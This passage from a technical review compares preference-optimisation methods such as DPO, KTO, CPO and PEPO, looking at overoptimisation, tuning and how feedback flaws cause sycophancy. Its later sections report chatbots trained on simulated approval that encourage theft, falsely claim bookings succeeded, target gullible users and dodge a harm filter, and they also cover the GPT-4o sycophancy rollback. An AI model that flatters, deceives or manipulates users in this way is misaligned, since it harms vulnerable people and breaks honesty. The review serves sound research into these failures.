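The description of RPO as needing knowledge of the data distribution is somewhat harsh, because RPO's loss only needs samples from the baseline, and the preferred responses provide them. But the theorem treats the average over the baseline as exact, whereas developers estimate it from the dataset. Nobody has yet proved a guarantee for a DPO-like method that covers general policy classes and needs no knowledge of the data distribution.

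### PEPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters

Barla and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Yi-34B on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many different models. Llama-3-70B judged each trained model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts against the answers that model gave before this training. DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped significantly on every model. PEPO's rose and then levelled off when it used two ensemble members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Adding more members made Zephyr and Mistral worse because each member had less data.

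The researchers also compared PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus an imitation term, taking each method at its best epoch.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

The imitation term in this test covered both preferred and rejected responses, to estimate the data distribution. RPO as originally proposed imitates only preferred responses, so the last column may understate its performance. All results come from a single random seed, and the standard errors reflect only variation between prompts.

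It is also unclear how much of PEPO's advantage comes from pessimism, since simply averaging several models often improves predictions. In a comparison of sampling methods, the version with the highest win rate used the members' mean probability minus a tenth of their standard deviation. The theoretical guarantee for that version requires subtracting √(L − 1) standard deviations, at least ten times as much. Because the winning version is so close to a plain average, averaging may account for part of the gain.

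Exact sampling became impractical as training went on. The members' agreement fell towards zero, the sampler often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and one evaluation took about 80 hours on an A100. Barla and colleagues therefore ran the main experiments with a faster version that takes the lowest probability for each token rather than for each whole response, which cut the evaluation to about 1.25 hours. The version based on the mean and standard deviation took around 4 hours and needed only 1.2 attempts per answer.

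The token-level version is even more pessimistic than the original. Barla and colleagues prove that its shortfall still depends only on the product of two terms, coverage of the rival policy and an estimation error. But they do not bound that error, and extra pessimism can increase it.

Training adds little overhead because PEPO's members share one frozen model, differ only in small added sets of parameters, and each process only their own part of the data. Training four members in parallel cut an epoch for the Llama model from 3.6 hours to 0.9, but used four processors instead of one. Generation takes more compute because every member has to score each token. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, which makes it unsuitable as an intermediate stage before further training.

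### Dynamic labels and penalties for uncertainty

A pessimistic method can still damage a good starting model. This can happen when the model already favours an excellent response, but that response appears in only one comparison and loses by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO, χPO, DPO with an imitation term and their own POWER can all fail in such a case. The imitation term doesn't help because it only raises the probability of responses that won. Their full method, POWER-DL, adds dynamic labels, which shift during training towards the model's current preference. For rarely compared pairs, the label comes to match the model's preference before the model has changed much, so the gradient shrinks. For frequently compared pairs, the model learns the recorded preference first. However, their proof of this concerns isolated pairs, and most pairs in a real dataset appear only once.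 On AlpacaEval 2, POWER-DL had the highest length-adjusted win rate of the methods tested in each of four settings. With a Llama-3-8B base model trained on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.0%, against 23.7% for POWER alone and 22.5% for DPO. CPO reached only 7.0%, although its formula resembles POWER's.

Other methods estimate the uncertainty in each response's reward and subtract it from the reward. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) show that if the true reward of each response lies within κ(x, y) of its estimate, the best policy for the worst case is the ideal DPO policy multiplied by exp( −κ(x, y)/β ) and normalised. Developers could therefore correct an existing DPO model without retraining it. They calculate κ from the network of comparisons for each prompt, giving a larger penalty to responses with few links to the others. They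 prove that the true rewards lie within these limits with high probability if a chain of comparisons connects all the responses. But typical datasets compare only two responses per prompt, so almost every response a model could write has no links. In a simulated gridworld, their method achieved a return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. Their language-model test used a simplified correction on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The correction left preference accuracy at 58% and slightly widened the log-probability gap between preferred and dispreferred responses, but these results are weak evidence of the quality of new text.

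Ethayarajh and colleagues offered no comparable guarantee for KTO, and Barla and colleagues leave it out of their table of DPO-like methods whose bounds depend only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. A proof like those for RPO, χPO or PEPO would need a quantity in the loss that grows when the data provide little information about a response, and KTO's loss has no such quantity.

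## How do KTO, CPO and their rivals fare when training is pushed?

No proof covers KTO, or CPO as people usually run it, so the case for both methods rests on experiments. Most published comparisons run each method once and score only the finished model.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of overoptimisation measures quality repeatedly, either during training or at increasing levels of KL divergence, because a method that declines early can finish with the same score as one that declines late.

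The test also needs several values of β for each method, because the same β restrains different losses by different amounts. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight objectives on the same data. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO, 0.001 for IPO and 1.0 for SimPO. The common default of 0.1 is more than thirty times the best value for DPO. Learning rates need separate tuning for the same reason.

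The judge should be independent of the training labels. If the judge shares the labels' errors, a model can exploit those errors and still appear to improve. The field's most popular setup only partly meets this requirement, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in the training data, UltraFeedback, and a version of GPT-4 judges the benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

Besides the eight-objective comparison, three studies meet at least some of these conditions. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) tested KTO and variants that update the reference policy during training. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land et al., 2024) looked for warning signs that quality is about to fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) reweighted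 the training pairs as the policy changed.

| Study | Quality tracked against | Values of β or equivalent | Learning rates | Judge | KTO or CPO? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, moving reference | KL divergence | 4 to 6 | 1 | GPT-4 | KTO |
| Shi and colleagues | Training steps, likelihood | 6 | 2 | Separate reward model | Neither |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Training time, KL divergence | 3 | 1 | Gold model that labelled the data | Neither |
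| Gorbatovski and colleagues, eight objectives | KL divergence | 6 or more | Up to 4 | GPT-4, maths answers | A close relative of KTO |

### How trust-region methods move the reference policy

In the moving-reference study, Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the weakening of DPO's push as the margin m grows can trap the policy. The second derivative of the DPO loss for one pair is

∇²L = −σ(−m) ∇²m + σ(−m) (1 − σ(−m)) ∇m ∇mᵀ.

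Both terms contain σ(−m), so the loss surface flattens as the margin m grows. The researchers reason that if the preferred responses have begun to lose probability by then, further training is unlikely to reverse the decline easily.

Their remedy has two forms. A soft update blends the policy's parameters into those of the reference after every step:

π_ref ← α π + (1 − α) π_ref.

A hard update replaces the reference model with the current policy every τ steps. The resulting methods are TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, where TR stands for trust region, an optimisation technique that limits how far each stage can move from the one before.

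A hard update replaces the reference model with the current policy, which resets every log-ratio to zero. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight on a DPO pair whose margin had reached 3 rises from 0.005 back to 0.050, and the loss no longer accounts for how far the policy has already moved. Trust-region methods therefore loosen the restraint of a fixed reference, as Humanline does for KTO. If they still reduce overoptimisation, distance from the starting model is not harmful in itself.

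Some evidence supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and TR-DPO, choosing β values so that both models ended up equally far from the SFT model. The TR-DPO model gave higher probabilities than the DPO model to both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, which suggests that less probability had moved to responses outside the data.

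How closely the reference follows the policy does not explain which settings work. One pass through the dialogue data takes about 1,256 steps, so a hard update with τ = 512 moves the reference only twice. With a soft update at α = 0.6, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by less than one step. Both settings beat plain DPO on this data. But a hard update every 64 steps, where the lag falls between those two, lost to plain DPO in 51.0% of comparisons and won 29.6%.

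### Does KTO overoptimise?

In the toy text-generation task from Rafailov and colleagues, plain KTO did not overoptimise. Over 100 runs, DPO and IPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while KTO raised the probability of the preferred sequence, which its loss favours.

KTO overoptimised on real dialogue. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with plain KTO and its trust-region version, TR-KTO, at values of β between 0.01 and 0.5. GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. The two versions scored about the same at low KL divergence. As KL divergence grew, plain KTO's ratings fell, while TR-KTO's peaked higher and fell less. DPO and IPO followed the same pattern.

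This is the most direct evidence on whether KTO resists overoptimisation, and it shows that capping the influence of each example does not stop quality from falling. But the experiment is small: each point on the curve is a finished model trained at a different β, and the average ratings differ by at most about one point on a ten-point scale. The curves also compare each method with its own trust-region version, so they do not establish whether KTO declines later than DPO.

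KTO's gain from a moving reference has two possible explanations. The policy may have been overoptimising against the fixed reference, as the dialogue curves suggest. Or saturation may have stopped useful learning too soon, and resetting the log-ratios may have restarted it. Neither explanation fits the idea that KTO's built-in restraint stops training at the right point.

The gains were also fragile. The table shows how often each trust-region method won and lost against its plain version on the dialogue data; the remaining comparisons were ties.

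| Setting | TR-DPO wins / losses (%) | TR-KTO wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 40.0 / 37.8 | 11.0 / 78.6 |
| α = 0.6 | 42.4 / 32.4 | 37.4 / 34.4 |
| α = 0.8 | 39.2 / 41.6 | 6.0 / 86.0 |
| τ = 64 | 29.6 / 51.0 | 2.6 / 88.0 |
| τ = 512 | 41.8 / 34.2 | 40.4 / 33.6 |
| τ = 1,024 | 42.8 / 34.6 | 11.8 / 79.0 |

Even TR-KTO's best result here, at τ = 512, is less than two standard errors from a tie. The result at τ = 1,024 is hard to explain. If each KTO batch held 128 pairs, as for DPO, this run was identical to plain KTO for the first four fifths of training, and the learning rate had fallen to about a fifth of its peak by the time the reference moved. A single late reset should not have done so much damage, so some of these runs may have failed.

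On Reddit summaries, TR-KTO with τ = 512 beat plain KTO by 50.8% to 35.8% at 6.9 billion parameters and by 50.8% to 34.2% at 12 billion.

### Warning signs of falling quality

Developers would not need a perfectly restrained objective if they could tell when to stop training, but DPO's training loss and its accuracy on held-out pairs are poor guides to this. Shi and colleagues looked for better guides by training two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's, each at six levels of regularisation. A separate reward model estimated how likely each policy's answers were to beat those of other chatbots on 433 prompts.

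Quality was usually highest when the preferred responses were moderately likely. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line. With DPO and IPO, runs with very large likelihood gaps between preferred and dispreferred responses got worse after about 1,000 steps, or roughly half an epoch on UltraFeedback. Output length was not significantly correlated with the likelihood of preferred responses, so it does not explain the pattern.

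Output was more varied when models assigned lower likelihood to the preferred responses, and the researchers credit this variety for the early gains. But models that kept these likelihoods high did better on factual questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a trade-off that a single chat score can hide.

The first warning sign is a reversal in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which Shi and colleagues calculated over the ten most probable tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the model gives the one from the preferred response a probability of 90% and the other 10%. The entropy is 0.47 bits. As training moves probability to the other token, entropy rises to 1 bit when the two are equal, then falls back to 0.47 bits when the other token reaches 90%. A rise followed by a fall can therefore mean that other tokens have become more probable than those in the preferred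 responses. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy and quality often reversed direction at the same point.

The hinge-loss runs showed a different sign. Entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so the models sampled unlikely tokens more often. This makes output more random and can lead a model to mix languages. Developers can monitor both signs without a judge. Shi and colleagues propose using them to decide when to stop training, but they identified them from completed training curves and did not compare the resulting stopping rule with others.

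The study also tested DPO with an added imitation term, at four strengths and three values of β. The term barely changed quality when it barely changed the likelihood of preferred responses, and when it did raise that likelihood, it could raise it too far. An imitation term like CPO's can therefore prevent one kind of failure and still leave the model short of its best performance. The study did not test CPO's combination of an imitation term and no reference policy.

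### Reweighting old data

DPO's implicit restraint weakens as the policy moves away from the model that produced the data. Nguyen and colleagues show why by expanding the loss near the start of training. With h as the log-ratio gap between the two responses in a pair,

−log σ(βh) ≈ log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

The middle term favours a wider gap, while the squared term penalises it. If the responses were fresh samples from the policy, the squared term would act as a KL penalty, because its gradient would point in the same direction as that of the KL divergence. With a fixed dataset, this holds only approximately, and only while the policy stays close to the reference.

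Their method, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

w = [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] · [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ],

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. In the earlier example about South Africa's president, the log-ratios after some training were +2 and −5, so the weight is e^(−3), or about 0.05. If both responses lost 10 nats, the weight would be about two billionths, and the pair would practically drop out of training. This works like early stopping for pairs that the policy would no longer write. It also means that IS-DPO will not restore a good response once both responses in its pair have become unlikely.

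Nguyen and colleagues tested IS-DPO on Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, using a gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. They trained for two epochs at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, DPO, DPO with an imitation term and DPO with a length penalty peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then got worse as KL divergence grew. χPO avoided this overoptimisation. IS-DPO kept improving or held steady, and its KL divergence settled at around 30 nats. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods and scored higher, so it does not simply keep the policy closer to the reference.

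The decline of DPO with an imitation term is relevant to CPO, which also relies on one. But the DPO variant kept a reference policy, which CPO drops, and results depend heavily on the term's weight. All the methods used the same learning rate of one millionth, so some might have done better with tuning. As in the original gold-model experiment, the curves measure resistance to estimation error but not to faults in the labels.

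### How much do the baselines matter?

The trust-region study also reports final scores for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4 judges the responses on both. The base model first had supervised fine-tuning on a public dataset of conversations. The instruct model was already a finished chatbot and wrote its own training responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) for AlpacaEval 2 and raw win rates for Arena-Hard. The trust-region rows use hard updates with τ = 32.

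| Method | AlpacaEval 2, base | Arena-Hard, base | AlpacaEval 2, instruct | Arena-Hard, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| TR-KTO | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

The scores for plain DPO, IPO and KTO come from the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced. KTO's AlpacaEval 2 score is 4 points below DPO's with the base model and 7 points below with the instruct model. With the base model, TR-KTO gains much less than TR-DPO or TR-IPO. Other update settings raised TR-KTO to as much as 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, but picking the best of many settings by their scores on that same benchmark exaggerates the gain.

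The 2024 version of *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* reports the same trust-region scores as the later version but different baseline scores. In the 2024 version, plain KTO scored 15.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with the base model, so TR-KTO's gain was 0.7 points instead of 2.3. Plain IPO scored 8.9% on Arena-Hard, half its later figure, so TR-IPO's gain was 12.2 points instead of 3.3. Much of the apparent gain therefore depends on who trained the baseline.

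Tuning β with a fixed reference can also work as well as updating the reference during training. In the eight-objective comparison, IPO with a fixed reference and a well-chosen β scored 28.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same as TR-IPO with Llama 3. The models differ slightly, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the original IPO baseline was far from the best IPO can do.

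### What remains after tuning?

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran their eight-objective comparison on several models and published the final version in 2026. It leaves out KTO but includes APO-Zero, whose loss for a pair is

−σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] ) + σ( β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

Apart from a constant, APO-Zero's loss is KTO's loss on one good and one bad response, with equal weights and the reference point z0 fixed at zero. In the original KTO experiments, fixing z0 at zero changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.4 points, so APO-Zero is a reasonable stand-in for KTO. The table shows win rates for Reddit summaries and Arena-Hard, and average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

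| Method | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Maths, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 17.3 | 30.8 |

All four methods are close on summaries. APO-Zero's deficit against DPO on Arena-Hard could be chance, since the scores have margins of error of nearly 2 points, but it is more convincing as part of a pattern. On chat benchmarks with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, all four objectives that depend on the difference between two responses beat all four that score each response separately, as KTO does. If the grouping made no difference, the probability of such a complete split would be 1 in 70. The same split appeared on chat with Mistral 7B and, on average, in maths with Qwen2.5 14B, but not with the smaller Llama.

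The researchers suggest that objectives that score each response separately use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't improve their ranking. This puts KTO-like losses at a disadvantage when the data consist of comparisons, but not when developers have only labels for individual responses.

When the researchers plotted quality against KL divergence for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the pairwise objectives reached higher scores, but the confidence intervals overlapped. APO-Zero did best at β = 0.003, where the gradient weight on an example does not fall to half its maximum until the log-ratio has changed by nearly 600 nats. Saturation therefore hardly restrains training at this setting. Training for only one epoch with a falling learning rate probably did more to limit the policy.

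Even this search may have missed the best learning rates, because for the same Llama model DPO did best at the highest rate tested and APO-Zero at the lowest. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the opposite order for KTO, which usually needed a higher learning rate than DPO, so a developer cannot safely copy the best rate from one setup to another.

### Length and the choice of judge

Judges often prefer longer answers, so a method can climb a ranking simply by making a model more verbose. With the Llama 3 instruct model, TR-DPO with hard updates beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.3 points in raw win rate but by only 2.5 after adjusting for length, so much of the raw gain seems to come from longer answers. A method's effect on length also depends on the data. On Anthropic's dialogue data, models trained with TR-DPO generally wrote shorter answers than those trained with DPO at a similar KL divergence.

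Two judges can also rate the same change in length completely differently. Nguyen and colleagues compared five methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, using both a trained reward model and GPT-4 as judges.

| Method | Reward-model win rate | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 |
| DPO with imitation term | 81.5 | 66.5 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 |

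DPO with a length penalty ranks second according to the reward model and last according to GPT-4. IS-DPO ranks first according to both, which makes its advantage on this dataset more credible. On AlpacaEval 2, though, χPO scored 6.9%, IS-DPO 6.3% and DPO 5.8%, and differences that small could easily be chance.

### The missing experiment for CPO

Nobody appears to have published a sweep of KL budgets for CPO. This is the largest gap in the evidence on CPO as a defence against overoptimisation, because existing results can't show whether its imitation term delays the decline in quality, reduces it or only lowers the peak.

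The available comparisons measure finished models. Saeidi and colleagues compared DPO with several alternatives, including CPO and KTO, on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored by a language model. They tested models with and without prior supervised fine-tuning. However, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, the study used a single model size and a fixed β, so a method's rank could reflect how well that β suited it. CPO scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2 in Rashidinejad and Tian's test, but this could be due to too much restraint as easily as too little.

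Like CPO, odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines an imitation term with a preference loss that has no reference policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues used ORPO to train Llama 3.1 8B in three ways.

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| ORPO with imitation term, no prior SFT | 14.8 |
| SFT, then ORPO with imitation term | 13.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO without imitation term | 24.1 |
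| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 |

Removing the imitation term after supervised fine-tuning raised the score by more than 10 points. The term may have kept the model too close to preferred answers that were not especially good. It could do the same in CPO, although CPO uses a different preference loss and the balance between the two terms depends on the software.

CPO has no reference policy, but it can still be tested properly by measuring the trained model's KL divergence from the SFT model it started from, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did for ORPO and SimPO. A test of CPO would have to vary the imitation weight as well as β and the learning rate. Four imitation weights, six values of β and four learning rates would make 96 runs. Each run in the eight-objective comparison took three to six hours on eight A100 processors. At that rate, the sweep would take roughly 100 to 200 processor-days, compared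 with 651 for that whole study.

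## What happens when the feedback itself rewards the wrong thing?

Conservative objectives mainly protect against estimation error, which occurs when the data contain too little information about a response. They protect much less against misspecification, the other source of overoptimisation, in which labellers or automatic metrics (like those behind CPO's translation data) consistently reward a flaw.

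### Why caution does not remove a bias

Suppose users state a false belief, and a model can either agree or correct them. Labellers compare the two answers 1,000 times and choose the agreeing one 60% of the time because it is more pleasant to read. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer's estimated reward is then log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher, with a standard error of 0.06. A pessimistic algorithm that subtracts one standard error from this advantage still has 0.34 left, so it ranks the agreeing answer first.

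More data make this worse. With 100,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.006 and the pessimistic estimate rises to 0.40. Pessimism discounts rewards that have little data behind them, but here plenty of data support the flawed reward.

The table shows how often the ideal policy would agree with the user if the reference policy did so 10% of the time.

| Method | Agrees with the false belief (%) |
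|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10.0 |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 86.5 |
| RLHF with pessimistic reward, 1,000 comparisons, β = 0.1 | 77.1 |
| RLHF with pessimistic reward, 100,000 comparisons, β = 0.1 | 85.7 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 33.1 |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.5 | 20.0 |

Conservative methods can still limit how far training amplifies the flaw. χPO and a larger β both keep the rate of agreement far below 86.5%, but they also limit gains in any useful behaviour that labellers prefer just as strongly. No method in the table brings the rate below the reference policy's 10%.

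An imitation term can add to the problem. In this example, 60% of the preferred answers agree with the user, so CPO's imitation term raises the policy's rate of agreement from 10% towards 60%. With equal weights, KTO also tends to keep moving the policy towards the majority's choice.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of the argument, assuming unlimited data. Training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for the reference policy's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make the model agree more often under strong optimisation, even if correcting answers score better on average. The change is small when nearly all the reference policy's answers are already of one kind.

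They also measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each question where a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the best of n responses made the model more sycophantic on those questions as n grew, and less sycophantic on the others.

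Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers whenever the user's belief is false. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would return the rate of agreement to 10%. But applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false and detecting agreement reliably, information that the preference labels don't contain. The model could also learn to exploit a faulty detector. The researchers have not tested the full remedy on a trained model.

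### KTO trained on simulated approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the kind of feedback KTO is designed for, can reward flaws because users may enjoy flattery, miss an error, or rate advice before its consequences appear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to train chatbots on simulated approval in four environments.

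| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
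| Political questions | A user reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training kept it from behaving badly except in some of the action-advice conversations. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad, then ran one epoch of KTO on these examples, usually with β = 0.1. The updated model produced the next round's conversations.

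Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. One simulated user was a pharmacist who wanted to pay for gambling by selling medicine from work. The trained model called this "a temporary loan" and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Each user came with a short profile, which described susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others appropriately.

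The model could also learn from subtler cues. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and ordinary users, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another test, the opening descriptions were identical, so the model could tell the users apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with ordinary users.

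KTO's cap on the influence of each example offers little protection here. The cap helps when a few wrong labels contradict many correct ones, but these harmful examples are consistent with one another. The cues also let the model learn from these examples without changing how it treats other users. If the top sixteenth is chosen from all users' conversations together, 2% of users could supply up to a third of the examples labelled good.

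Williams and colleagues attribute the behaviour to imperfect feedback rather than to KTO. In early experiments, they fine-tuned the model on only the best conversations, without KTO's loss, and got similar results, although training was slower and less reliable. KTO's restraint did not prevent the behaviour in the main results, but these do not compare KTO with DPO, so they do not show how much that restraint slowed it.

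### Why repeated rounds matter

When a model is trained in rounds rather than in one pass over a fixed dataset, the changes from each round shape the next set of examples. If one round makes the model slightly more flattering, users see more flattering answers in the next round and reward the most flattering of those. If a behaviour starts in 1% of answers and each round multiplies its odds by four, it appears in about 4% of answers after one round and 72% after four.

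Fresh feedback also makes a pessimistic uncertainty penalty less effective, because the dataset gains more examples of users rewarding the behaviour as it becomes common. Replacing the reference policy each round would also reset KTO's saturation.

The experiment cannot show how often this would happen in practice, because language models played all the users and some of the situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that consistently failed. But the result with 2% of users suggests that harmful approval can affect training even when it is rare.

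### Which safeguards helped?

The researchers first tried mixing safety data into every round, with preferred responses marked good and dispreferred ones bad. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy environment, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, but it did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A likely reason is that the model learned good behaviour in other situations from the safety data, which did not contradict the approval from susceptible users.

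Filtering the training data worked better. The researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o mini judged harmful, or used them as negative examples. They tried several versions of the filter, which often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

With the booking assistant, the filter stopped the model from inventing successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. This let it avoid reporting that the tool had failed, and was harder for the filter to catch. In the therapy and political environments, the filter removed many of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

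Models trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. To detect the problem, developers would have had to examine conversations with the susceptible users.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

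Testing did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model. The rollout finished on 25 April, and the company began reverting to the earlier version three days later.

Approval data may therefore have caused harm in a real product, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and also mentioned changes to memory and fresher data. The rollback isn't evidence about KTO, because OpenAI described reinforcement learning with several reward signals and did not mention KTO. Its account suggests that a second signal, which rewarded something other than approval, provided the useful restraint. The trial was not an independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of user feedback as the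 new reward.

### Sycophancy from a fixed dataset

A single pass over fixed data can also make a model more sycophantic, even when the data contain no obvious flattery. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. The "contrastive preference optimization" in their title means any method that learns from good and bad responses, and they did not test the CPO of Xu and colleagues.

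In about half of the preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the dispreferred one. The larger model's answers are generally better, but it also gives in to users more often. The researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged each correct answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?". Qwen3-32B abandoned its answer 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows the results for OLMo 3 after different kinds of training.

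| Training | Abandoned a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.5 |
| SFT on preferred responses | 21.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 |
| APO-Zero | 32.4 |
| KTO | 33.6 |
| SimPO | 39.2 |
| IPO | 42.4 |
| ORPO | 44.1 |

KTO and its close relative APO-Zero did no better than DPO. ORPO, which includes an imitation term, did worst of the methods in the table. The exact ranking is uncertain because learning rates differed between some methods, and many second answers from the IPO and KTO models contained no recognisable choice. But all the preference methods increased sycophancy more than plain imitation did.

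The IPO result may be the closest thing to a test of CPO. The listed settings include CPO's imitation weight, set to 1, which suggests that the researchers used Hugging Face's CPO software with IPO's loss. If so, this run, like CPO, had an imitation term and no reference policy. It still more than tripled the original rate.

Searching the data for sycophancy would not have revealed the cause. A language-model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy did not reduce it.

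The models that wrote the responses had a much larger effect. Across 15 pairs of these models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as preferred, reduced sycophancy to 0.6% but badly damaged the trained model's accuracy.

Training on less of this data limited the effect. DPO on 10,000 pairs written by the two Qwen models gave a rate of 14.3%, compared with 27.3% for 50,000 and 33.0% for 100,000. But the model also learned the intended preferences more slowly, following a similar curve. Like a larger β, using less data reduces useful learning along with the flaw.

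### When the reference policy already has the flaw

Keeping a policy close to its reference preserves any flaws the reference has. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

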